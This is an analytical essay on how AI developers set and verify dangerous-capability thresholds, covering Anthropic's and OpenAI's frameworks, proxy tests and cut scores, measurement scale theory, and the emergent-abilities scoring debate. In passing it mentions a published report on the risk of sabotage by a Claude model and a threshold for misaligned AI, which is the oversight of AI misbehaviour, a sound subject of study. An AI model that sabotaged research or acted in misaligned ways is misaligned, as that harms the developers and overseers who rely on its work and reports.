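# Scale types and item response models for setting dangerous capability thresholds

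## How safety frameworks decide that a capability threshold has been crossed

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy on which model abilities would be dangerous and which safeguards it will put in place once a model has them. A capability threshold is the level of such an ability at which the framework requires new safeguards. These may be filters on what users can get from the model, or tighter security to prevent theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In some cases the developer stops deploying the model, or stops training more capable ones, until the safeguards are ready.

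The first frameworks appeared in late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework. More than a dozen developers had followed by mid-2025, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members then included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The frameworks of these six companies each cover at least two of three dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and harmful autonomous behavior, which includes AI that automates AI research faster than anyone can govern it. Because the damage in each case could be very large, quick and hard to reverse, a developer needs a trigger that it can observe before the first disaster.

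### Why the trigger is usually a capability

The most direct trigger would be a risk threshold, which caps the estimated probability of a harm of a given size, much as aviation regulators cap the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. But aviation has long records of well-understood failures, and AI has almost none. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, concludes that reliable risk estimates are too hard to produce for now.

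A compute threshold, which limits the amount of computation used to train a model, is far easier to apply because the developer can calculate that amount before training starts. Models trained with more compute have so far tended to be more capable. But better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed limit can miss a small dangerous model and flag a large harmless one. The Forum would use compute only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

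Capability thresholds became the most common kind because a model's capabilities are more closely tied to harm than the size of its training run is, and developers can test them without estimating how often terrorists will attempt an attack. But the danger also depends on who uses the model and in what setting. The Forum therefore separates the "enabling capability" threshold, which a model crosses when it could cause extreme harm without further safeguards, from a later judgment on whether the model, with its safeguards, is fit to deploy or train further. A developer can declare that a model has crossed the threshold without declaring it unsafe to release.

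### Thresholds in words

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July 8, 2026 has four capability thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research and development. None covers cyberattacks. A model reaches the lower weapons threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" now needed to make novel weapons. Footnotes add that there are perhaps hundreds of these experts, that a team might have millions of dollars, and that the weapon could do harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. These figures describe a scenario and are not test scores.

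OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical, in each of its three categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Under its general definitions, a High model "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while a Critical model could open "unprecedented new pathways". For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) defines a Critical model as one that, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown weaknesses in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them "without a person guiding each step".

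The safeguards attached to these levels vary. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the 2025 revision, noted that High biological capability called for both security controls and protection against misuse, whereas High self-improvement capability called only for security controls. OpenAI had not yet specified its response to the Critical level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by August 2026 a model was close to the Critical level in cybersecurity and the company was rewriting the framework.

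Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the closest to being numerical. A model reaches it if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company can also reach it through "dramatic acceleration", which means that Anthropic observes or expects aggregate AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate, and that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models.

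Even here, "double" needs interpretation. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year when compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, so the gain is 9 × 9 = 81, not 18. The logarithm of the gain is therefore the quantity that doubles. Someone who measured progress in other units could find a different multiple for the same year.

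Anthropic uses numerical tests to apply this wording but has deliberately kept them out of it. In October 2024 it stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance and began to require an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each threshold. It argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or raise the alarm too soon, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. That is a fair point, because tests quickly become too easy for new models, but it also means that outsiders cannot tell from the policy which result would have led to a different decision. Anthropic has also changed the wording itself, revising the automated research threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

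### From a harm to a declaration

A developer has to work through a series of steps to decide whether a particular model has crossed a threshold, because a phrase such as "significantly help" does not settle the question by itself. Biological weapons are a convenient example.

1. The developer starts from a harm it wants to prevent, say an attack with a biological weapon that kills thousands of people.
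2. Specialists work out what a model would have to do to make the attack likelier. They might conclude that it would have to guide someone with an undergraduate science degree through producing and releasing a known pathogen. This is the dangerous capability.
3. Nobody can test that directly, since the test would consist of making the weapon. The developer chooses a proxy evaluation, a test whose score stands in for the capability. It might give non-experts harmless laboratory tasks that call for similar skills, and compare how they do with and without the model.
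4. The test produces a score.
5. The developer compares the score with a cut score, the value at or above which the threshold counts as crossed.
6. Named people decide. At Anthropic, internal experts draft the risk assessment, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy, make the final determination. Outside reviewers may disagree in public, but they have no vote.

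Every step is an inference, and precision at a late step cannot correct a mistake at an early one. If a lack of laboratory skill is not what holds attackers back, even a very accurate measurement of laboratory skill will not help determine whether a dangerous threshold has been crossed.

The guidance is least specific about the cut score. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is written for developers some way behind the leaders and presents its numbers unusually plainly. For biology, it lists a multiple-choice test on laboratory protocols, with reference scores of 79% for a human expert, 73.1% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 57.4% for the older GPT-4o. It leaves the cut score blank for the developer to fill in and advises setting it "significantly below human expert performance" as a precaution. A developer could follow that advice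 with a cut score of 70%, which o1-preview exceeds but GPT-4o does not, or 40%, which both exceed.

### What a score contains

A task, or item, is a single question or job that a model completes fully, partly, or not at all. A benchmark is a standardized set of tasks marked in a fixed way, so that results are comparable between models and over time. The pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed. The score is the number that summarizes the whole test, very often the average pass rate over all the tasks.

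Two models with the same average benchmark score can differ in how useful they are to an attacker. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and each model tries every task ten times. One model always passes 50 tasks and never passes the other 50, while the other passes every task on five of its ten tries. Both score 50%, so a cut score of 50% doesn't distinguish them. An attacker might find the second model much more useful if failed attempts have no consequences, or the first if a single failure would ruin the plan.

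A cut score is also incomplete without its marking rule. In METR's template, the models' results on the protocol test come from the most common answer among 32 attempts, while those on another biology benchmark come from a single attempt. A model may fail because it lacks the ability or because nobody gave it suitable tools and instructions, so a cut score also needs to specify how hard the testers tried, which the field calls elicitation. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy page that its 2024 review of its own compliance found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as prompting the model to reason step by step. The company considered the risk of a serious underestimate low.

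Developers start with cheaper tests and run the most expensive ones on only some models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a rough order. The cheapest test compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model already judged safe by the developer. If the new model scores higher, testers can check whether it removes a specific bottleneck, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. If no bottleneck remains, they can simulate a large part of an attack from beginning to end, with and without the model. The later tests give stronger evidence about the real danger, but they need human participants and take much longer.

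### Ruling a capability out, and showing that it is there

Many of these tests can show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Far fewer can show that it has one.

To rule out a capability, METR recommends testing the model on a task that is a prerequisite for it. The testers then try as hard to get the model through the task as a malicious actor with the full weights might, including by training it further and giving it the best available tools. If the model still fails, it very likely lacks the capability. Passing the task, however, does not show that the model has the capability. A model that answers every question about laboratory protocols may still be of little use to a novice working in a lab, because the questions cover only part of what the novice needs.

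METR asks developers to publish two kinds of score. The first is an early warning score, below which the developer is confident that the model has not reached the threshold. The second is a hazard indicator, the score the developer would expect from a model that had reached it. If these were 40% and 70%, a developer whose model scored 55% could not rule the capability out, but would have no good evidence that it was present. Under METR's template, a developer that cannot show reasonably strong evidence that the capability is absent must add the safeguards, or halt development and deployment until it can.

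Leading developers have reached this middle ground. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the automated research threshold then in force, but wrote that ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, so that the precaution would not depend wholly on that determination.

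OpenAI passed through both stages with a single model, Astra. It had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level, but it first announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra, meaning that it had not shown the capability was absent. On September 1, 2026, after further evaluations, OpenAI made a positive finding, declaring that Astra met the Critical threshold. Anthropic also made a positive finding that month, about a lower threshold. It judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that the model fell short of replacing rare experts.

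### A threshold met by expectation

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amended share prospectus that it had met its automated research threshold. Zinner (2026) explained in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, the company had written in the published safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had met the threshold. METR (2026), which tested the model before release, was uncertain but also thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic's two statements are compatible because its policy lets it count a doubling that it only expects.

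Anthropic's models may have been close to the threshold for months. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the figures in Anthropic's unredacted report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, just below the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed it by then.

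This case raises the question of whether capability thresholds give warning early enough. A benchmark trend bends upward only after the research behind it is finished, and Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it had occurred. The choice of 2 as the threshold also needs a reason if it is to be more than a convention, because an acceleration of 1.97 is hardly safer than one of 2, and a developer that had chosen 1.5 or 3 would have faced its decision at a different time.

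## Scale types and the threshold statements each one allows

Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on whether progress has doubled, and the answer can change with the units used to measure progress. The choice of units has much less effect on whether a model has reached a cut score. The theory of scale types, which came out of a dispute over whether anyone can measure a sensation, explains why.

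In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether sensation could be measured. The committee used a scale of loudness as its test case and argued for seven years without reaching agreement. One member held that a law relating the strength of a sensation to the strength of its stimulus was meaningless until someone explained what it meant to add sensations. Stevens, a Harvard psychologist who had helped construct the loudness scale, replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that the real dispute was over the meaning of "measurement".

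Stevens defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to a rule. Different rules produce different kinds of scale. He suggested identifying a scale's kind by which changes to its numbers leave them usable for every purpose they served before. Such a change is called an admissible transformation.

### Stevens's four types

| Scale type | Admissible transformations | Everyday example | What they preserve |
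|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any relabeling that keeps different things distinct | Numbers on football shirts | Which things are the same and which differ |
| Ordinal | Any strictly increasing function | Hardness of minerals | Order |
| Interval | x → ax + b, with a > 0 | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | Ratios of differences |
| Ratio | x → ax, with a > 0 | Length in inches or feet | Ratios of values |

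A football team can swap two players' numbers without losing any information, as long as everyone knows about the swap. Mineralogists rank one mineral above another if it scratches the other, so they could square all their hardness numbers without changing the order, but they could not swap two of them.

The unit and the zero of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales are both conventions. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as one at 10°C, since in Fahrenheit the two temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees. But a rise of 20°C is twice a rise of 10°C on either scale. Length has a true zero and only its unit is a convention, so a plank twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in feet.

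Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, add the absolute scale, on which no change is admissible. Their example is counting, because there is no unit to choose when counting seven people in a room. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, also treat probability as an absolute scale.

A scale type depends on both the numbers and the property they are supposed to measure. A pass rate comes from two counts, so it exactly measures the share of tasks passed. It doesn't measure ability in the same way, since someone who gets six answers out of ten right on a math test is not 50% better at math than someone who gets four. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, makes this comparison and argues that benchmark scores roughly preserve the order of models' capabilities but not the distances between them.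 For example, a score of 40% can be an exact measure of the share of laboratory questions answered correctly, but at best an ordinal measure of how much a model would help someone build a weapon.

### Meaningful statements

Stevens used admissible transformations to decide which statistics a scientist may calculate, and later theorists applied them to whole statements. In *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, Suppes (1959) compares two sentences about the sun. "The mass of the sun is greater than 10⁶" is neither true nor false until someone supplies a unit, but "The mass of the sun is at least ten times that of the earth" is true in every unit.

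Suppes and Zinnes turned this into a general definition, under which a numerical statement is meaningful if and only if every admissible transformation leaves its truth or falsity unchanged. Suppose yesterday's high was 100°F and today's is 110°F. Today's high is 1.10 times yesterday's in Fahrenheit but 1.15 times yesterday's in Celsius (43.3 and 37.8), so "Today's high is 1.1 times yesterday's" is meaningless for ordinary temperature scales. Now suppose the highs on three successive days are 60, 79 and 99°F. The first rise is 0.95 times the second (19/20), and this ratio is the same in Celsius, so the comparison is meaningful.

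"Meaningful" is a technical term here, and a false or trivial statement can be meaningful. *All you ever wanted to know about meaningfulness* describes how Louis Narens later made meaningfulness a basic concept of set theory alongside membership, but the 1963 definition is enough for thresholds.

Dividing ordinal scores by another quantity can produce a ranking that depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Suppes imagines a psychologist who divides children's scores on an ordinal intelligence test by their ages. A seven-year-old scores 3 and a twelve-year-old scores 7, so the older child has the higher quotient, 0.58 against 0.43. An ordinal scale allows any change that preserves the order of the scores, so the 3 could become a 6 while the 7 stays the same. The younger child's quotient would then be 0.86, reversing the ranking even though neither child's performance has changed. A ranking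 of AI models by benchmark score per dollar could reverse in the same way if the score is only an ordinal measure of capability.

### Four sentences about thresholds

The least demanding threshold statement is "Model A is at or above the cut", which needs only an ordinal scale. If s is the model's score, c is the cut score and f is any strictly increasing function, then s ≥ c exactly when f(s) ≥ f(c). A developer can square positive scores, take their logarithms or stretch one end of the scale, and the same models will be at or above the cut as long as the cut is transformed in the same way.

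When scores are rescaled, the cut score has to be converted too. GPT-5 originally scored 2.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single number for general capability that the research group Epoch AI fits to many benchmarks. It now scores 150 because Epoch changed how it sets the scale. If a company had written a cut score of 3 into its policy and forgotten to convert it, almost every model would be over the threshold. A new test or marking rule does more than rescale the scores, because it can change which of two models scores higher.

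If ratings express only an order, whether their average crosses a threshold can depend on how the categories are numbered. Suppose three experts rate a model's help with a dangerous task from 1 to 5, and the developer has set its threshold at an average of 3. Ratings of 2, 2 and 5 average 3, so the model crosses. But the developer could just as well label the top two categories 3.5 and 4. The average would then be 2.67 and the model would not cross, though the experts' opinions and the threshold are unchanged. The median rating is below the threshold under any such relabeling, which is why Stevens allowed medians on ordinal scales and had reservations about means.

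"The model is halfway to the threshold" requires more than an ordinal scale. If "halfway" is measured from an earlier model's score, the statement compares two differences, so an interval scale is enough. If it is measured from zero capability, the statement requires a ratio scale. For example, if the earlier model scored 40, the new one scores 55 and the threshold is 70, the new model is exactly halfway from the earlier score to the threshold. Squaring all three numbers preserves their order but puts the new model only 43% of the way there. Other increasing functions could give any fraction between 0 and 1.

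"Progress has doubled" compares two rates, each a change in score divided by a length of time. Changing the index's unit or zero doesn't affect the comparison, so an interval scale is again enough. But a nonlinear change to the scale can turn a doubling into a steady pace or a slowdown. This is a problem for any threshold that depends on a slope ratio, the growth rate of a capability index after some date divided by the rate before it. "The new model is twice as capable as the old one" is an even stronger claim, because it assumes a true zero of capability.

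"We have a safety margin of ten points" is the least informative of the four statements, although it sounds the most concrete. It is true or false once someone names the test, but Suppes and Zinnes point out that such a statement is relative to an arbitrary choice of units. The reader wants to know whether ten points is a lot. One could answer by comparing the margin with, say, the largest gain between any two successive models, but comparing differences requires an interval scale. On an ordinal scale, ten points near one end may cover more capability than thirty in the middle, and one could not tell this from the score alone.

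### The same three models, with different warnings

Suppose three successive models pass 1%, 2% and 4% of the tasks in a test, and the threshold for dangerous capability is 50%. How close is the third model to being dangerous?

In raw score, the latest step was 2 percentage points and 46 remain, which makes 23 more steps of that size.

The same results can also be expressed in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The odds are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing, so a model that passes 4% of tasks has odds of 4 to 96, or 1 to 24. The log-odds are −3.89 at 2%, −3.18 at 4% and 0 at 50%. The latest step, from 2% to 4%, was 0.714, and the remaining distance to 50% is 3.178, or about 4.5 steps of the same size.

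A third possibility is to count doublings of the pass rate. The table compares the three.

| Scale | Latest step | Distance to the cut | Steps left | Next scores if the step stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 2 points | 46 points | 23 | 6%, 8%, 10%, 12%, 14% |
| Log-odds | 0.714 | 3.178 | 4.5 | 8%, 15%, 26%, 42%, 60% |
| Doublings | 1 | 3.64 | 3.6 | 8%, 16%, 32%, 64% |

If the developer released a model every six months, it would expect to cross the cut after eleven and a half years on the raw scale, two and a half years in log-odds and two years in doublings. All three scales are increasing functions of the same pass rate, so they identify the same best model, show that no model has reached the cut, and will show a crossing on the same day. But they give different answers to most of what a planner would want to know before then, including when to expect a crossing.

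Whether progress is speeding up also depends on the scale. In raw points, the steps were 1 and then 2, so the rate of progress doubled. In log-odds, the steps were 0.703 and 0.714, an increase of 1.5%. Measured in doublings, progress did not accelerate.

If the results were only ordinal and no other information were available, none of these forecasts would have a basis. Someone could rescale the results with an increasing function that puts the cut a hundred steps away, or a hundredth of a step away.

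Constant steps in raw score already fit the past results poorly, since the second step was twice the first, whereas constant steps in log-odds fit them well. The next model will provide a further check, since a pass rate of 6% would favor the raw scale and 8% would count heavily against it. A developer can therefore test a forecast without first deciding what type of scale the scores form. Three models are very little evidence, though, and a result of 8% would not distinguish constant steps in log-odds from repeated doubling. Even an accurate forecast of the pass rate would not show that equal steps add equal amounts of danger.

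The choice of scale matters less in the middle of the range. On the laboratory protocol test in METR's template, where the reference scores run from 57% to 79%, o1-preview has covered 73% of the distance from GPT-4o to the human expert in raw score and 68% in log-odds. Few decisions would depend on that difference. But early warnings come from the bottom of the range, where models still fail nearly all dangerous tasks and the scales diverge.

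### Should scale types govern statistics?

Many statisticians have rejected the idea that a scale type should restrict what anyone calculates. The best-known attack is a two-page story by Lord (1953), *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*. A professor sells shirt numbers to football teams from a vending machine. Somebody tampers with the machine, and the freshmen complain that their numbers are too low. A statistician compares the mean of the freshmen's 1,600 numbers, 50.3, with the mean of all the numbers originally in the machine, 54.3 (standard deviation 16). The gap is ten standard errors, and the chance of so large a gap in a random sample is less than 1 in 100 whatever the shape of the distribution. The professor objects that football numbers are only labels and can't be averaged. The statistician replies that the calculation works the same way whatever the numbers stand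 for.

The statistician is clearly right about the machine. So it seems that a calculation Stevens's rule forbids on nominal numbers has led to a sensible conclusion, and that the rule is wrong.

In *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009) trace the flaw in Lord's argument to what he takes the numbers to measure. The numbers are nominal as labels for players, but the statistician uses them to draw a conclusion about the machine's bias toward low numbers, which their mean measures on an interval scale. To show this, the two authors imagine combining two machines by drawing from each in turn, which averages their biases much as mixing equal volumes of water averages their temperatures. Lord conceded part of the point in 1954, when he wrote that anyone who wants an unambiguous conclusion about a merely ordinal property, independent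 of the scale used, should choose statistics that depend only on order. Zand Scholten and Borsboom found only three citations of that follow-up.

This reply seems right to me as an account of the story, and it also applies to benchmarks. A developer may average pass rates and test whether one model really passes more tasks than another, because the conclusion is about passing tasks. The developer needs a further argument to conclude that one model is more dangerous than another.

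Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object on different grounds. According to Zand Scholten and Borsboom, they argue that real data often do not fit neatly into Stevens's types, and that the type is not a characteristic of the data, since the same numbers can relate to different properties at different levels. The second point is correct. It counts against labeling a benchmark "ratio" or "ordinal" without saying what the benchmark is supposed to measure, but it does not seem to count against the modern theory, in which the type depends on both the numbers and the property.

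The complaint about untidy data is stronger. Suppes and Zinnes had partly anticipated it by allowing for scales that are only approximately interval. Suppose an experimenter can rank the differences between objects but cannot say how large they are. With three objects at 1, 1.5 and 3, once the first two values are fixed, any third value above 2 gives the same ranking. With twenty or more objects and no very large or small gaps, the same kind of ranking can determine the values quite closely. So a scale can carry much more information than order alone without having exact intervals. A capability score could be such a scale, but someone would have to show that it is.

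Other, more pragmatic critics say that the forbidden statistics usually agree with the permitted ones, so using them does little harm. Stevens more or less accepted this. He granted means on ordinal scales "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because they often lead to fruitful results, but warned that they are in error to the extent that the intervals are unequal. This argument is probably good enough for comparing two models in the middle of a test's range, but it is much weaker for a forecast from 4% to 50%, where the result depends almost entirely on the relative size of the intervals.

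### Michell's charge

The psychologist Joel Michell objects, more fundamentally, that psychologists assume the attributes they study are quantities and never test the assumption. The levels of an attribute can have an order without having distances between them. If mathematical ability is like that, no scoring method can measure how much better one person is than another, because no such amount exists.

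Michell's criticism also applies to Stevens. Under Stevens's definition, any consistent rule for assigning numbers counts as measurement. Stevens later claimed to have ratio scales of sensation because he had told his subjects to match ratios. Luce and Suppes report that Michell considers this little more than a play on the word "ratio".

Luce and Suppes agree with the physicists that the rule for assigning numbers must rest on facts that an experiment could contradict. But they deny that these facts can come only from physically adding things together, such as laying rods end to end. In conjoint measurement, for example, the evidence for quantity is how two factors combine to produce an effect. So Michell's demand can sometimes be met, but it has not been met for ordinary ability tests, which Luce and Suppes exclude from their theory because, they say, nobody has supplied the axioms.

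AI benchmarks have the same problem. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) gives the example of ranking 100 language models by their accuracy on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. It argues that this scores the models, but that measurement requires the scores to correspond in a principled way to some underlying property. It proposes borrowing the statistical models of psychological testing. Michell's criticism covers these models too, because they can simply assume that the ability score has equal intervals.

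Psychologists usually defend using scales whose type has not been established by saying that they cannot wait until it is. Zand Scholten and Borsboom think research would stop if everyone first had to establish the type of every scale. They want researchers to commit to a type, give plausible arguments for it, and check whether their conclusions depend on the particular numbers chosen.

AI developers can't wait either, but they don't have to if they are only reporting whether a model has crossed a threshold, because that requires only order. A developer that announces a margin or a rate has to justify more than order. It could at least repeat the calculation on several plausible scales and prepare for the shortest warning. In the example above, safeguards that are ready within four models will also be ready if the threshold is 23 models away, but safeguards scheduled for 23 models away could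 be far too late.

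## All-or-nothing scores and continuous scores

Low pass rates, like the three models' 1%, 2% and 4% in the earlier example, can hide a lot of progress. An all-or-nothing score gives credit only for completing the whole task, so it can stay near zero while a model learns most of what the task requires. A continuous score, such as the probability a model gives to the right answer, can change much earlier, and a partial-credit score, which counts the steps completed, often can too.

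People use the word "discontinuous" for three different things in this debate:

- A scoring rule is discontinuous if a tiny change in the model's output can move the score from 0 to 1, as when one wrong digit makes an answer worthless.
- A capability is discontinuous if a little more training produces a large change in what the model can do, however anyone scores it.
- A decision is discontinuous if the developer must either declare a threshold crossed or not.

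*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that a quantity rising in arbitrarily small increments still produces a jump when a pass mark converts it to 0 or 1. With a continuous score, the developer still has to make a yes-or-no decision. If the cut score is 70, models scoring 69.9 and 70.1 are almost the same, but only the second triggers the safeguards.

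### How small improvements become a jump

Suppose a task has L steps, a model passes each step with probability p, the steps are independent, and one failure ruins the whole attempt. The model passes the first two steps with probability p × p, the first three with probability p × p × p, and all L with probability p^L. For a task with ten steps:

| Chance of passing each step | Average steps passed, if the model tries all ten | Chance of completing the task |
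|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

On a ten-step task with independent steps, raising the per-step success rate from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 8 percentage points to the completion rate, and raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 24. Improvements below 0.5 barely change the completion rate, because even at 0.5 the model completes the task only about once in a thousand attempts. The rise is sharper for longer tasks. With 100 steps, a model that passes 95% of steps completes 0.6% of tasks, and one that passes 99% completes 37%.

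Completing the ten-step task half the time corresponds to passing each step 93.3% of the time. For a fixed number of steps L, the completion rate p^L increases with the per-step pass rate p, so switching between the two scores can change forecasts but not the ranking of models or the day a model crosses the cut. The same is true of any increasing rescaling.

When some steps are harder than others, the average step score and the task completion rate can rank models differently. On a ten-step task, a model that always passes nine steps and never passes the tenth averages 90% but never completes the task. A model that passes each step 80% of the time, independently of the others, has a lower average but completes the task about 11% of the time.

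The steps of a real task are rarely independent. If a model passes 90% of steps on average, its completion rate on a ten-step task could be anything from 0 to 90%. It is 90% if all the failures fall in one attempt out of ten, and 0 if every attempt contains exactly one failure. If the steps were independent, it would be p^L, where p is the accuracy per step and L is the number of steps, which gives 35% here. Failures often bunch together, for example when a model misunderstands the task at the start. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models also make more mistakes when they can see their own earlier ones, which adds to the bunching. Bunching makes p^L an underestimate. But in the same experiments, accuracy per step fell as tasks got longer, so a p measured on short tasks can make p^L an overestimate for long ones.

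The ability to recover from mistakes may matter even more. Suppose a model passes each step 70% of the time, but detects its failures and can try each step up to three times. It then passes a given step with probability 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973, and all ten steps with probability 76% instead of 3%. So p^L explains why all-or-nothing scores rise so steeply, but it poorly predicts the success rate of an AI agent that checks its own work.

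### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They plotted published results from five families of models against training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero until about 2 × 10²² FLOP and then jumped, while those of Google's LaMDA models jumped at about 10²³. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

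Wei and his co-authors considered whether all-or-nothing scoring caused the jumps in models' scores. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, the models gave the right answers steadily higher probability even while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought the lack of partial credit was "at best an incomplete explanation", because the jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right.

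Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that scoring explained far more than this. They noted that models' average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) falls smoothly as the models grow. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and all L tokens in an answer must be right, its accuracy is roughly p^L, which looks like a sudden jump on a graph as p rises. They acknowledged that tokens are not really independent, as this formula assumes, but its curves had the same shape as the published ones.

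They then tested the idea on four GPT-3 models by marking the same answers in two ways. Under exact matching, the ability to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit numbers appeared suddenly. When they instead counted how many tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct each answer, the improvement was smooth. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models got answers exactly right more often than chance.

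"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that two of the 39 scoring rules on BIG-Bench accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. Both rules, exact matching and multiple-choice grading, are all-or-nothing. Multiple-choice grading gives a question 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise, so the paper's argument about all-or-nothing scores also applies to classification tasks. LaMDA's jumps in performance disappeared when its multiple-choice answers were rescored with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the truth.

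The arithmetic result is convincing because the answers stayed the same and only the scoring changed. But counting wrong tokens may not measure arithmetic ability, since an answer that is off by one and an answer that is off by thousands can each contain a single wrong digit. The paper claims only that some of the emergent abilities reported earlier were products of the analysis, and it allows that others may be real.

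*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) provides the best evidence for real thresholds in ability. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same data, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on 12 datasets. They compared scores with pretraining loss (a model's average error in predicting text) rather than with model size. On eight datasets, scores improved steadily from the beginning. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

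Du and colleagues repeated the analysis of the two exams with continuous scores and still found the turning point. The Brier score improved before the loss fell to 2.2, but it never got better than 0.75, which is what a model gets by giving all four options equal probability. The models were becoming less confident in bad guesses without learning any answers. A smoothly improving Brier score is therefore not always evidence of growing ability.

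Scores climbed gradually after the turning point rather than jumping, but the change would still have surprised anyone who was watching only those exams. The loss figure of 2.2 depends on the training text and on how the developer splits text into tokens, which is one difficulty with using loss as a limit.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives one reason why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict under almost any scoring rule, which is that comparing the right answer only with the other listed options weakens the link between score and training compute. The researchers measured how closely the score on each question followed training compute, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On one reasoning benchmark, they first scored models by the logarithm of the probability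 of the right answer out of everything the model could have written, and the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they considered only the listed options, the share of questions above 0.75 fell to 40%. Switching to the Brier score did not strengthen the correlation, and switching to accuracy weakened it further.

All-or-nothing scores on multiple-choice questions are hard to predict because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 40% will choose it if the other three options have 20% each, but not if one of them has 60%. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting how the probability of each wrong option will change, and these changes do not cancel out over many questions.

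More recent work supports a mixed view. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers also see sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in the loss on single examples. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports several continuous measures changing abruptly at the same time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. The report gives the example of models improving sharply at adding large numbers when prompted to work step by step. A better prompt can thus produce a jump after a developer has finished testing, whatever scoring rule the developer used.

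### Predicting the sharp score directly

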